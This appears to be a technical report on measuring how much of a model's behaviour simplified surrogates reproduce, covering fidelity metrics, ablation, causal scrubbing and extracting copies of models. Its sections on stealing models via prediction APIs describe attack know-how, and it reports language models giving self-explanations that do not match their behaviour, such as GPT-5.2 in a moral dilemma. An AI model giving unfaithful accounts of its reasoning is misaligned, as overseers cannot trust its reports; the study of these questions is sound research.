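# Counterfactual coverage: how much of a model's behaviour a simplified explanation must reproduce

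## What it means for a simple explanation to cover a model's behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does well at some task. People can predict almost nothing about what the network will do by reading those numbers, so they often try to understand it by building something smaller that behaves like it, such as a decision tree, a diagram of causes and effects, a short program, or a selection of the network's own parts. In this report, the *model* is the trained network and the *surrogate* is the smaller object.

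Replacing a model with a simpler surrogate is attractive because people can analyse the surrogate in ways that are infeasible with the model. For example, an auditor can read a ten-line rule for granting loans and see whether it is lawful. But the auditor's conclusion applies to the real model only where the two behave alike, and a much smaller surrogate will usually differ from the model somewhere. The practical question is how much of the model's behaviour the surrogate must reproduce, and under which conditions. "Counterfactual coverage" is a descriptive phrase for that share, not an established metric with one agreed formula.

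### The general form of the standard

A *query* is one test of the surrogate: an input, together with any change that the tester makes inside the model while it runs. Counterfactual coverage is then the probability that model and surrogate agree, within a tolerance, on a query drawn from a stated distribution:

coverage = Pr over q ~ Q ( d(M(q), S(q)) ≤ ε )

M(q) is the model's answer to query q, and S(q) is the surrogate's. The distance between the two answers is d, the tolerance is ε, and Q is the probability distribution over queries.

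*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explaining neural networks, gives a closely related formula. It treats every explanation as a surrogate for answering queries, and defines an explanatory task by a distribution of queries, a class of admissible surrogates, and a measure of discrepancy between answers. A surrogate's score is its expected discrepancy. If the discrepancy is 1 when two answers differ by more than ε and 0 otherwise, the score equals one minus the coverage.

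The formula measures *fidelity*, the agreement between surrogate and model, whether or not either is correct about the world. A good surrogate for a credit model therefore reproduces the model's bad decisions too.

Any percentage of this kind depends on four choices, and the set of queries usually matters most. Testers can use *in-distribution* inputs, which resemble those used to train the model or build the surrogate, or *out-of-distribution* inputs, which do not. A surrogate can perform well on one type of input and badly on the other.

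Testers also have to decide what to compare. A language model, given some text, produces a probability for every possible next word. One can compare only the top choice, or all the probabilities, or the *loss*, a penalty that is small when the model gave the right answer a high probability. Suppose a model puts 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no", while its surrogate puts 60% on "yes" and 40% on "no". The top choices agree and the probabilities do not. The usual measure of that gap is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

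KL(p ‖ s) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / s(y) )

Here p stands for the model's probabilities, s for the surrogate's, and the sum is over the possible answers y. The example comes to 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Comparing average losses is less strict in one respect, because a surrogate can do worse than the model on some inputs and better on others, and so have the same average loss while disagreeing with the model on nearly every input. *Loss recovered*, the percentage of the gap between a baseline's loss and the model's loss that a surrogate closes, has the same weakness.

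The tolerance sets the largest distance that counts as a pass. The yes/no surrogate passes at a KL tolerance of 0.3 but fails at 0.1. Coverage is an average over queries, but someone who needs a worst-case standard can use the largest distance on any query in the set. One large disagreement is then enough for the surrogate to fail.

### A loan model with one rare exception

An invented loan model shows how much these choices can change the coverage figure. The model approves applicants who earn at least $40,000 a year and refuses the rest, but it reverses this rule for any applicant whose file has the code 7Q. There are 20 possible codes, and one applicant in 10,000 has 7Q. The surrogate is the income rule alone.

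| Queries | Coverage of the income rule |
|---|---|
| Applicants as they naturally arrive | 99.99% |
| Applicants with code 7Q | 0% |
| Natural incomes, with the 20 codes drawn evenly | 95% |
| Applicants without code 7Q | 100% |

Every row is correct and uses the same model, surrogate and tolerance. Which row matters depends on how codes get into files. If a clerk assigns 7Q at random, the income rule gives the wrong answer for one applicant in 10,000, which a bank might accept. If applicants fill in the field themselves, the 99.99% figure is nearly useless, because any low earner who hears about the code can use it. Random testing is unlikely to expose the problem, since a sample of 1,000 natural applicants contains no 7Q file about nine times in ten.

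In the last row of the table, the author claims agreement only on an explicit set of inputs, called the *declared domain*. This is a respectable way to present an incomplete surrogate, but the author has to know about 7Q to write it.

### Changing the input and changing the inside of the model

What the loan model would have decided if the same applicant had carried code 7Q is an ordinary counterfactual question. The tester answers it by editing the input and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which Google's language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a small function that returns random numbers. The model said that one call would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min",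 but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The explanation "the parameter names mislead the model" predicts that change.

Researchers who look inside models also use "counterfactual" to describe an *intervention*, in which they keep the input the same and overwrite a value inside the model during a run to see how the output changes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a surrogate that matches a model on every input but can fail when an internal part is forced to a different value. The model receives a single bit, 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the bit, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The surrogate keeps only A and holds B at 0. It matches the model on both inputs, so its coverage over inputs is 100%. But if the input is 0 and B is forced to 1, the model outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. They also disagree if the input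 is 1 and A is forced to 0, because B still carries the bit in the model. There are eight ways to combine an input with a forced value for one part, and the surrogate matches the model on six of them, or 75%.

A surrogate that keeps only B does exactly as well on every count as one that keeps only the other part, so a preference for the smallest surrogate cannot decide between them. Only the surrogate that keeps both parts still matches the model under the interventions. The paper's general point is that when some surrogate answers every query perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect surrogates but never enlarge it. This is the main reason to intervene. Agreement on outputs establishes fidelity, but establishing *faithfulness*, the degree to which a surrogate reflects how the model computes its answer, requires evidence from inside the model.

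Evidence from inside a model does not necessarily help predict how changes to its input will affect its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that describe a model's internal values without altering them, and none made it better at judging which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Removing a part of a transformer

Most models that researchers intervene on today are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Its layers run in sequence, and the parts of each layer read from this stream and add their results back into it. One main kind of part, the *attention head*, moves information between tokens, for instance from a noun to the verb that must agree with it. The other main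 kind, the *MLP*, processes each token's numbers separately.

The surrogate is often a *circuit*, a subset of these parts and connections said to carry out one task. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model, which is called *ablation*. There are three common kinds. Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on a different input. For example, when the model processes a sentence beginning "The keys", researchers might replace a head's output with its output on the same sentence beginning "The key". This removes the information about grammatical number and leaves most other information in place.

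Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to expect that it represents an idle state. Because all parts share one stream, zeroing an irrelevant part can give later, relevant parts inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation too aggressive for this reason, and finds that a circuit needs more parts to perform well under it than under mean ablation.

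*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows how much the choice of ablation can affect results. Under mean ablation, circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy on the kind of input used to extract them. Under zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely. Circuits also did slightly better on their own kind of input than on others, but this advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. A circuit's coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the kind of ablation used, just as the loan surrogate's 99.99% is hard to interpret without the word "natural".

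### Why full coverage is not enough

An explanation can easily reach full coverage if its size doesn't matter. A table could list the loan model's decision for every whole-dollar income up to $200,000 paired with each of the 20 codes. It would have about four million rows and agree with the model on all of them, but it wouldn't explain the model, because a reader would still have to do the whole analysis to find the threshold and the exception. The income rule with one extra line about 7Q also scores 100%, and it is only two lines long.

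Coverage is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of simplicity. It helps to check how much coverage each addition to the explanation provides. The line about 7Q adds a hundredth of a percentage point on natural applicants and 100 points on applicants with the code. It is less clear how simple an explanation needs to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, and many published circuits would be too complex by that standard.

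A flexible surrogate can also appear to succeed on a model that has learned nothing, so a high score needs to be compared with what the same method achieves on such a model. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to human emotion because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it searched. In the paper's own test on film reviews, simple classifiers predicted positive or negative sentiment from the internal values of BERT, an older language model, and beat random guessing at every layer. But their success was statistically indistinguishable at every layer from that of classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

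### Rules that apply to part of the behaviour

One way to handle the tension between size and coverage is to explain less and state exactly where the explanation applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used "coverage" for how often people think they can predict a model, "precision" for how often those predictions are right, and "effort" for the work involved. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a later system that explains a single prediction with an if-then rule. For a model that rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule is: if "not" and "bad" both appear, expect "positive".

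Two numbers describe such a rule. Let f be the model, x the input to explain, and D a distribution of altered inputs z. Then:

precision = Pr ( f(z) = f(x), given that the rule applies to z )

coverage = Pr ( the rule applies to z )

The system searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least 95%. Without the search for coverage, the task would be trivial, because a rule that fits only x is always precise.

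On a data set of loans, with a model made of 400 decision trees, the rules averaged 99.3% precision and 28.4% coverage. Counterfactual coverage, as defined by the general formula, would combine the two. Such a rule matches the model on roughly 28% of loans and makes no prediction for the rest.

A study with 26 students who knew some machine learning suggests that a surrogate that abstains can be better than one that always answers. The students predicted an income model's decisions and could reply "I don't know". After seeing one rule, they made a prediction in 43.1% of cases and were right every time. After seeing one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that assigns a weight to each input feature, they made a prediction in 89.2% of cases and were right in 68.3% of those. LIME therefore led to more correct predictions across all cases, about 61% compared with 43%, but also to wrong predictions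 in more than a quarter of cases.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Language models can explain their own behaviour in words, but a written explanation can't be run on new inputs. To test it as a surrogate for the model, someone has to read it and predict the model's answers to altered questions. This tests the explanation's *counterfactual simulatability*.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Morocco. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that it was not. When an explanation did let readers infer the answer to an altered question, their inference matched the model's answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50%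 for random guessing. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

An 80% score leaves open how much of the work the explanation did, since a reader can often guess the model's answer without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the difference. They collected answers and explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a described patient has heart disease. In most of the pairs the altered question was another record from the same data, differing in at most two features. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as readers and predicted the answer to the altered question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

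gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about 35% of their errors. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations are therefore informative, but they leave most of the errors uncorrected.

Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The gain across moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes records. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average-case measure may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

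Their readers were language models, and people may learn less from the same kind of text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 participants predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

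## Copying a classifier from its answers

Unlike a written explanation, a decision tree makes predictions without a reader to interpret it, so a tester can run it beside the model on any number of inputs and count the disagreements. Researchers have done this since the 1990s with classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They give the model ordinary inputs and observe its outputs, without intervening on its internals.

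### Trees grown by querying a network

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as "is income below $40,000?", until it reaches a leaf that names a class. When a program learns a tree from a fixed set of examples, each test divides the examples, so the tests near the bottom are based on only a handful. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that avoids this shortage by using the trained network to label as many new examples as it needs.

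TREPAN first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's own answers, right or wrong. It then grows the tree one test at a time. To choose a test for a leaf, it generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf, drawing each feature from the values found in the training data, and runs the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before settling on a test. It always splits the leaf with the highest value of

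reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. Growth stops at 15 tests, which keeps the tree readable.

TREPAN also closes a leaf early when a statistical check indicates that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that arrive there. In the invented loan model, 99.99% of the applicants in each leaf get the same decision after a single test on income. TREPAN would stop there, and the tree would leave out the exception for code 7Q.

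Craven and Shavlik scored the tree's fidelity separately from its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly. They measured both on examples they had kept out of training.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
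| Promoters (DNA where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

On promoters, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network. The task has only two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and the accuracy figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all examples. The network was wrong on 9.4% of examples, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60% of its mistakes. The tree is a decent promoter detector, but it reveals little about where the network goes wrong.

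Which score matters therefore depends on what the tree is for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* distinguishes using a network to build a readable replacement, where accuracy is the key measure, from explaining the network itself. TREPAN works well for the first purpose. Its heart disease tree was more accurate than one that a standard program learned directly from the data, which scored only 71.0%.

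TREPAN draws each feature separately, which can produce unlikely combinations. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, so that the new inputs fall into similar clusters, and then sample from the part of the mixture that reaches a given leaf. They proved that with enough samples the tree converges on the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers sampling error, but even the ideal tree of that size may still differ from the model.

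In their results, fidelity was higher than accuracy. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed cases and false alarms. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) scored 0.749 at predicting prostate cancer, while the tree extracted from it scored 0.900 at predicting the forest's answers. Another forest scored only 0.24 at predicting diabetes risk. A good surrogate for a poor model can still be useful, because it may show what is wrong with the model. They report that the diabetes trees revealed a mix-up of cause and correlation, which a physician confirmed.

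### Agreement on which inputs

Security researchers needed similar measures for a different reason. Companies sell access to models and keep the models secret, and a customer may be able to build a copy from the answers. To judge how close such a copy comes, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, defined two error rates:

test error = (1/|D|) · Σ d(M(x), S(x)), summed over the inputs x in a test set D

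uniform error = (1/|U|) · Σ d(M(x), S(x)), summed over the inputs x in a set U

The distance d is 0 if the model and surrogate choose the same class and 1 if they don't. The test set resembles the training data. U contains inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space of possible inputs, and the researchers found that 10,000 were enough for stable estimates. Subtracting the error on either set from 1 gives a coverage figure.

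Agreement on uniform inputs can be higher or lower than agreement on test data. One copy of a decision tree for spam agreed with the original on 100% of uniform inputs but only 87.2% of test emails. The branches missing from the copy must cover a tiny part of the input space, yet about one in eight real emails falls into them. For a copy of a tree trained on a survey about steak, agreement was higher on test data (92.5%) than on uniform inputs (86.4%).

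Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out three goals for a copy, from easiest to hardest:

task accuracy = Pr over (x, y) ~ D_A ( S(x) = y )

fidelity = Pr over x ~ D_F ( S(x) = M(x) )

functional equivalence: S(x) = M(x) for every possible x

D_A is the distribution of real inputs x with their correct labels y, and D_F is any distribution of inputs that the tester chooses. Fidelity here is counterfactual coverage with plain inputs as queries and the model's top choice as the answer. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs. A copy that repeats all its answers has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while one that corrects all 100 mistakes has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. These scores don't determine what the copies do on other inputs.

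To find out how close a trained copy can get, Jagielski and colleagues copied a network that classifies pictures of clothing. They gave the copies every advantage, including the original's starting weights and the same order of training examples, so the only remaining source of difference was tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test pictures, 73.6% of pictures altered slightly to fool the original, and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs, which look like static. With different starting weights and a different order, agreement was almost the same on test pictures, at 93.4%, but fell to 60.2% on static.

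Few users care how a clothing classifier labels static, but the lower figure matters when someone claims that a copy is equivalent to the original, and the middle one when someone may be trying to deceive the classifier. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, recommends adding uniform inputs to any test of functional recovery, because a natural test set can miss entire branches of a decision tree. The spam example shows why uniform inputs can't replace natural ones.

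Functional equivalence is much harder to establish than either kind of agreement. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. The task is easier when the model has a simple, known form. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A limited number of answers is enough to determine every weight in such a model. The copies matched the originals on all tested inputs, with probabilities that differed by less than one part in a billion. The result extends to untested inputs because the model's form is known.

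High agreement can also go along with bad advice about how to change a decision. Consider a surrogate for the loan model that puts the income threshold at $41,000 instead of $40,000. It is wrong only about applicants who earn between the two amounts. But it tells every ordinary applicant below $40,000 to find $1,000 more than the model requires. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, score a surrogate on this directly:

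counterfactual fidelity error = | estimated change − actual change |

The actual change is the smallest change to one feature that flips the model's answer. The tester finds it by moving that feature in small steps and running the model each time. The estimated change is the surrogate's prediction of this amount, and the error is the difference between them, which is $1,000 for the $41,000 surrogate. White and d'Avila Garcez also checked LIME, the feature-weighting method, on a classifier of iris flowers. In about 20% of explanations, the score from LIME's formula differed from the classifier's probability by more than 0.4.

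### Students that fail to match their teachers

A tree may disagree with a network simply because it is too small. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested copying without that limitation. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller network that needs less computation. In their main experiments, Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly by reaching the same weights. They trained it on the teacher's probabilities alone, without the correct labels, and measured how often the two networks' top choices agreed and the average KL divergence between their probabilities.

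Students reached more than 99% agreement on test images with a small network and handwritten digits, once they had enough examples. Agreement stayed below 80% with a deeper network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even with the largest training set the researchers tried. A shallower network on the same photographs gave 77% agreement and an average KL divergence of 0.84, compared with 0.23 in the earlier yes/no example.

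Stanton and colleagues tested whether the students might not have seen the right examples. They used a teacher made of five networks and varied the training images by cropping, blending and generating new ones. The best method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for a simple one. They then checked agreement on the images the student had trained on, where a match should be easiest. For the shallower network, it was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

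The researchers concluded that training was failing to find a good solution. They tested this by starting the student partway between random weights and the teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a perfect student exists, but ordinary training doesn't reach it from a random start. Similarly, a surrogate used to explain a model may fit badly because the search missed a better one, rather than because the model is too complicated for that kind of surrogate.

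Stanton and colleagues also warn that agreement figures need a baseline for comparison. If three independently trained networks have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though neither was trained to copy the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues used students trained on a different teacher, which often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

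### What recent work has changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed how researchers interpret agreement more than it has raised it, and the biggest advance is in the controls. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students with the teacher's architecture never reached 100% agreement.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks to separate copying from coincidental agreement. One control group started from the same weights as the teacher but learned from the true labels instead of the teacher's answers, with the data in a different order. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images, and the control networks disagreed on 15.3%. The students' fidelity was therefore 84.9%, but almost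 none of it was due to distillation.

The students did copy more when the researchers trained the teacher on randomly distorted images. Students then disagreed with the teacher 13.6% of the time, and controls 19.6%. Agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on the images the teacher got wrong, far more than on the others. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, because students inherit errors. In a surrogate meant as an explanation, inheriting errors is useful. Accurate networks agree on most easy images anyway, so the model's mistakes are the best place to check whether a surrogate reflects that particular model.

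Researchers now also compare many surrogates with similar scores. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied networks that predict facts about people from census data. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. Fidelity remained very high when few units were off. On the income task, however, a single variant could differ from the unaltered copy on 8% to 10% of people. For 20% to 74% of people, at least one of the 5,000 variants in a set gave a different answer from the unaltered copy. The second range grows with the number of variants, so the first is the better guide to how far two good copies can differ.

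Some models' answers to the same input vary randomly between runs, which limits how closely a surrogate can match them. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies one such type of network. If the network gives its most common answer 90% of the time, no surrogate can match a single run more than 90% of the time on average. The paper estimates this ceiling by running the network 25 times on each input. Readers need the ceiling to judge whether 90% agreement is mediocre or the best possible result.

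Language models raise a further problem, because their answers are often whole paragraphs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores a copy's ability on six tasks separately from its fidelity, which it defines as the average similarity between 3,000 pairs of responses. This average differs from a coverage figure because it sets no threshold for agreement, and two responses can use similar words to give opposite advice. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured agreement on final answers separately from overlap in the written reasoning. Distillation improved the average performance of small student models by up to 10%. But in mathematics, better-performing students did not agree significantly more with their teachers, and students that did well did not always repeat their teachers'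 reasoning steps.

A surrogate can miss the part of a model's behaviour that made the model worth having. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined surrogates for networks that predict quantities. In several cases, a surrogate with high fidelity to the network predicted the real outcomes worse than a simple linear formula fitted directly to the data. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, argues that retaining the original model's score should not count by default as evidence of success, and that developers should report the losses that matter for the intended use.

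### Same answers, different computation

Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it, which is a stronger claim than that the two agree. Their own stability check gives a reason to doubt this. They extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. Even with the larger of two sample sizes, the trees had the same test at only 67% of corresponding positions. If each tree mirrored the forest's computation, the trees should match one another more closely.

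A surrogate can agree with a classifier on every input and still not work the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer for converting any random forest into a single tree with the same answer on every input. The forest's answer comes from a vote among its trees. Reversing one tree's vote might change some of the forest's answers, but the single tree has no corresponding part to alter. It therefore has complete fidelity to the forest's answers without being faithful to how the forest computes them. Richer surrogates, such as programs extracted from transformers, can have the same problem.

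This may not matter for predicting behaviour if someone has proved that the single tree and the forest are equivalent. An auditor who wants to know which applicants a bank refuses can then use the tree and be right about every one. A finite set of tests is weaker evidence, because it can't rule out a disagreement on an input that nobody tried. Without a proof, knowing how the forest computes its decisions is one of the few grounds for expecting the agreement to continue. That knowledge also matters if the bank later changes the model. If engineers retrain one tree in the forest, they can't use the old surrogate to work out which decisions will change.

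## Causal scrubbing of a bracket checker and of induction heads

To learn how a model computes its answers, a tester has to change values inside it and check whether the surrogate accounts for the results. By 2022 many researchers were running such tests, but they chose the changes separately for each explanation. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, proposed a general procedure. A researcher states an explanation in a fixed format, and an algorithm works out which internal changes should not hurt the model's performance if the explanation is right. The algorithm then makes all these changes at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

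### Turning an explanation into swaps

The method treats the model as a *computational graph*, in which each node is one step of the calculation and the arrows show which steps feed into which. In a transformer, a node might be one attention head. The last node is usually the loss, so the graph takes the correct answer as well as the input. The surrogate is a smaller graph whose nodes compute things people can describe. A mapping links each surrogate node to the model node that supposedly does the same job. The hypothesis consists of the two graphs and the mapping.

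In the researchers' small example, each input consists of three numbers and a label, True or False. Under the hypothesis, node A of the model computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether either number is; the third number and node C make no difference.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labelled True. Both start with a number greater than 3, so A should carry the same information in each. A tester can run the model on (5, 6, 7), overwrite A with its value from (8, 0, 4), and expect no change in the loss. The tester can do the same with D, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places. Overwriting B could change the loss, because the second number is greater than 3 only in (5, 6, 7).

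The full algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label.
2. For D, pick a random input on which D should have the same value. Suppose this is (8, 0, 4).
3. D now needs values of A and B that fit (8, 0, 4). For A, pick a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 5, 1). For B, pick one whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 1, 6).
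4. For everything that supposedly makes no difference, use random inputs. C gets its value from one of these. A receives the 9, but its second and third numbers come from another random input.
5. Run D on the resulting values of A, B and C, and compute the loss against the original label.

By the end, only the reference input's label is left. B has changed from "yes" to "no", but D should still be "yes" because A is. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. Each path through the model needs its own copy of the input, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the surrogate.

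In causal scrubbing, a query in the general coverage formula is a reference input together with a set of swaps, and the hypothesis determines the distribution of queries. The more specific the hypothesis, the more swaps it permits and the harder its test. The claim that everything in the model matters permits no swaps that could do damage, so it always passes. The researchers proved that their algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible while preserving the usual combinations of incoming values at each node of the surrogate.

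Causal scrubbing compares the model with an altered version of itself, without using the surrogate's output. The interchange interventions used in causal abstraction, by contrast, compare an altered model with the surrogate's prediction.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

The swaps are a form of resample ablation. Redwood Research prefers this to zero and mean ablation because people who call a part unimportant usually mean that its output carries none of the information about the current input that the task requires. A value from a randomly chosen other input tests that claim directly, because it has all the normal properties of the part's output except a connection to the current input. People rarely mean the stronger claim that the model never uses the output, which would imply that a tester could replace it with enormous numbers without breaking the model, and real models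 would break.

The mean, like zero, may be a value that the part never produces. For example, if a part's outputs lie on a ring, their mean lies in the empty centre. Replacing the part's output with such a value can worsen or improve performance, even if the part is irrelevant. Suppose a model that predicts a quantity gives higher answers whenever a certain part is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on inputs where the model already guesses too high, which makes the part look useful, but reduces the error where the model guesses too low.

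Replacing a part's output with a constant can also hide that the part matters. The researchers imagine a model trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training. The model normally relies on parts M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero makes the model use M3, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. If M2's output is instead replaced with its output on another input, the model uses that wrong information rather than switching to M3, and performance drops.

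Resampling has drawbacks too. In a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Neel Nanda says that any ablation takes a model somewhat outside its normal conditions. For instance, two heads may usually cancel part of each other's output but stop doing so when their values come from unrelated inputs. A low score may then be partly due to the test rather than to a mistake in the explanation. Researchers have not settled on one method since. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace a part's output with the constant that damages the loss least, and report that this identifies important components better than earlier methods.

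### Loss recovered

The researchers convert the average loss after all the swaps into a percentage:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the average loss of the unaltered model, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after the swaps. To calculate L_shuffled, the tester keeps the model's outputs but reassigns the correct answers at random among the inputs. The hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated gives this same loss, so it scores 0%.

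The result can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%, so it is not a true fraction. It exceeds 100% if the swaps improve the model, which can happen when they disable something that was causing errors. It is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than one with shuffled answers. The researchers describe the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat. Shuffling a confident model's answers produces confident mistakes, which have a much higher loss than cautious guesses made without any knowledge of the input. The bracket checker shows how large this effect can be.

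### The bracket checker

A string of brackets is balanced if its brackets all pair up, each opening bracket with a later closing one. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, although it has two brackets of each kind. The researchers studied a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. They tested their explanation only on randomly generated strings, about 26% of them balanced, which the model classified with 99.99% accuracy. The training data also contained strings designed to be difficult, on which the model performed poorly. The results therefore apply to a declared domain that leaves out the hardest inputs.

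According to the explanation, the model makes two checks. The count check tests whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The nesting check reads the string from right to left and fails if opening brackets ever outnumber closing ones. Two heads pass on the count result, and one head passes on the nesting result.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
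|---|---|
| Which heads pass on which check | 93% |
| The same, plus where the count heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the top row, plus how the nesting head combines its evidence | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

An earlier version of the claim in the top row left out the requirement that the string start with an opening bracket, and it recovered 88%. Adding the requirement raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Equal counts and the full count check agree on most strings, so a slightly wrong feature lowers the score only slightly.

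The claim that the count heads depend on a particular first-layer head, which measures the proportion of opening brackets, recovered 88%. As a control, the researchers replaced that first-layer head's output with its output on a random string, which treats the head's output as irrelevant, and still recovered 84%. The specific claim therefore accounts for about four percentage points, so the 88% is weaker support for it than it sounds.

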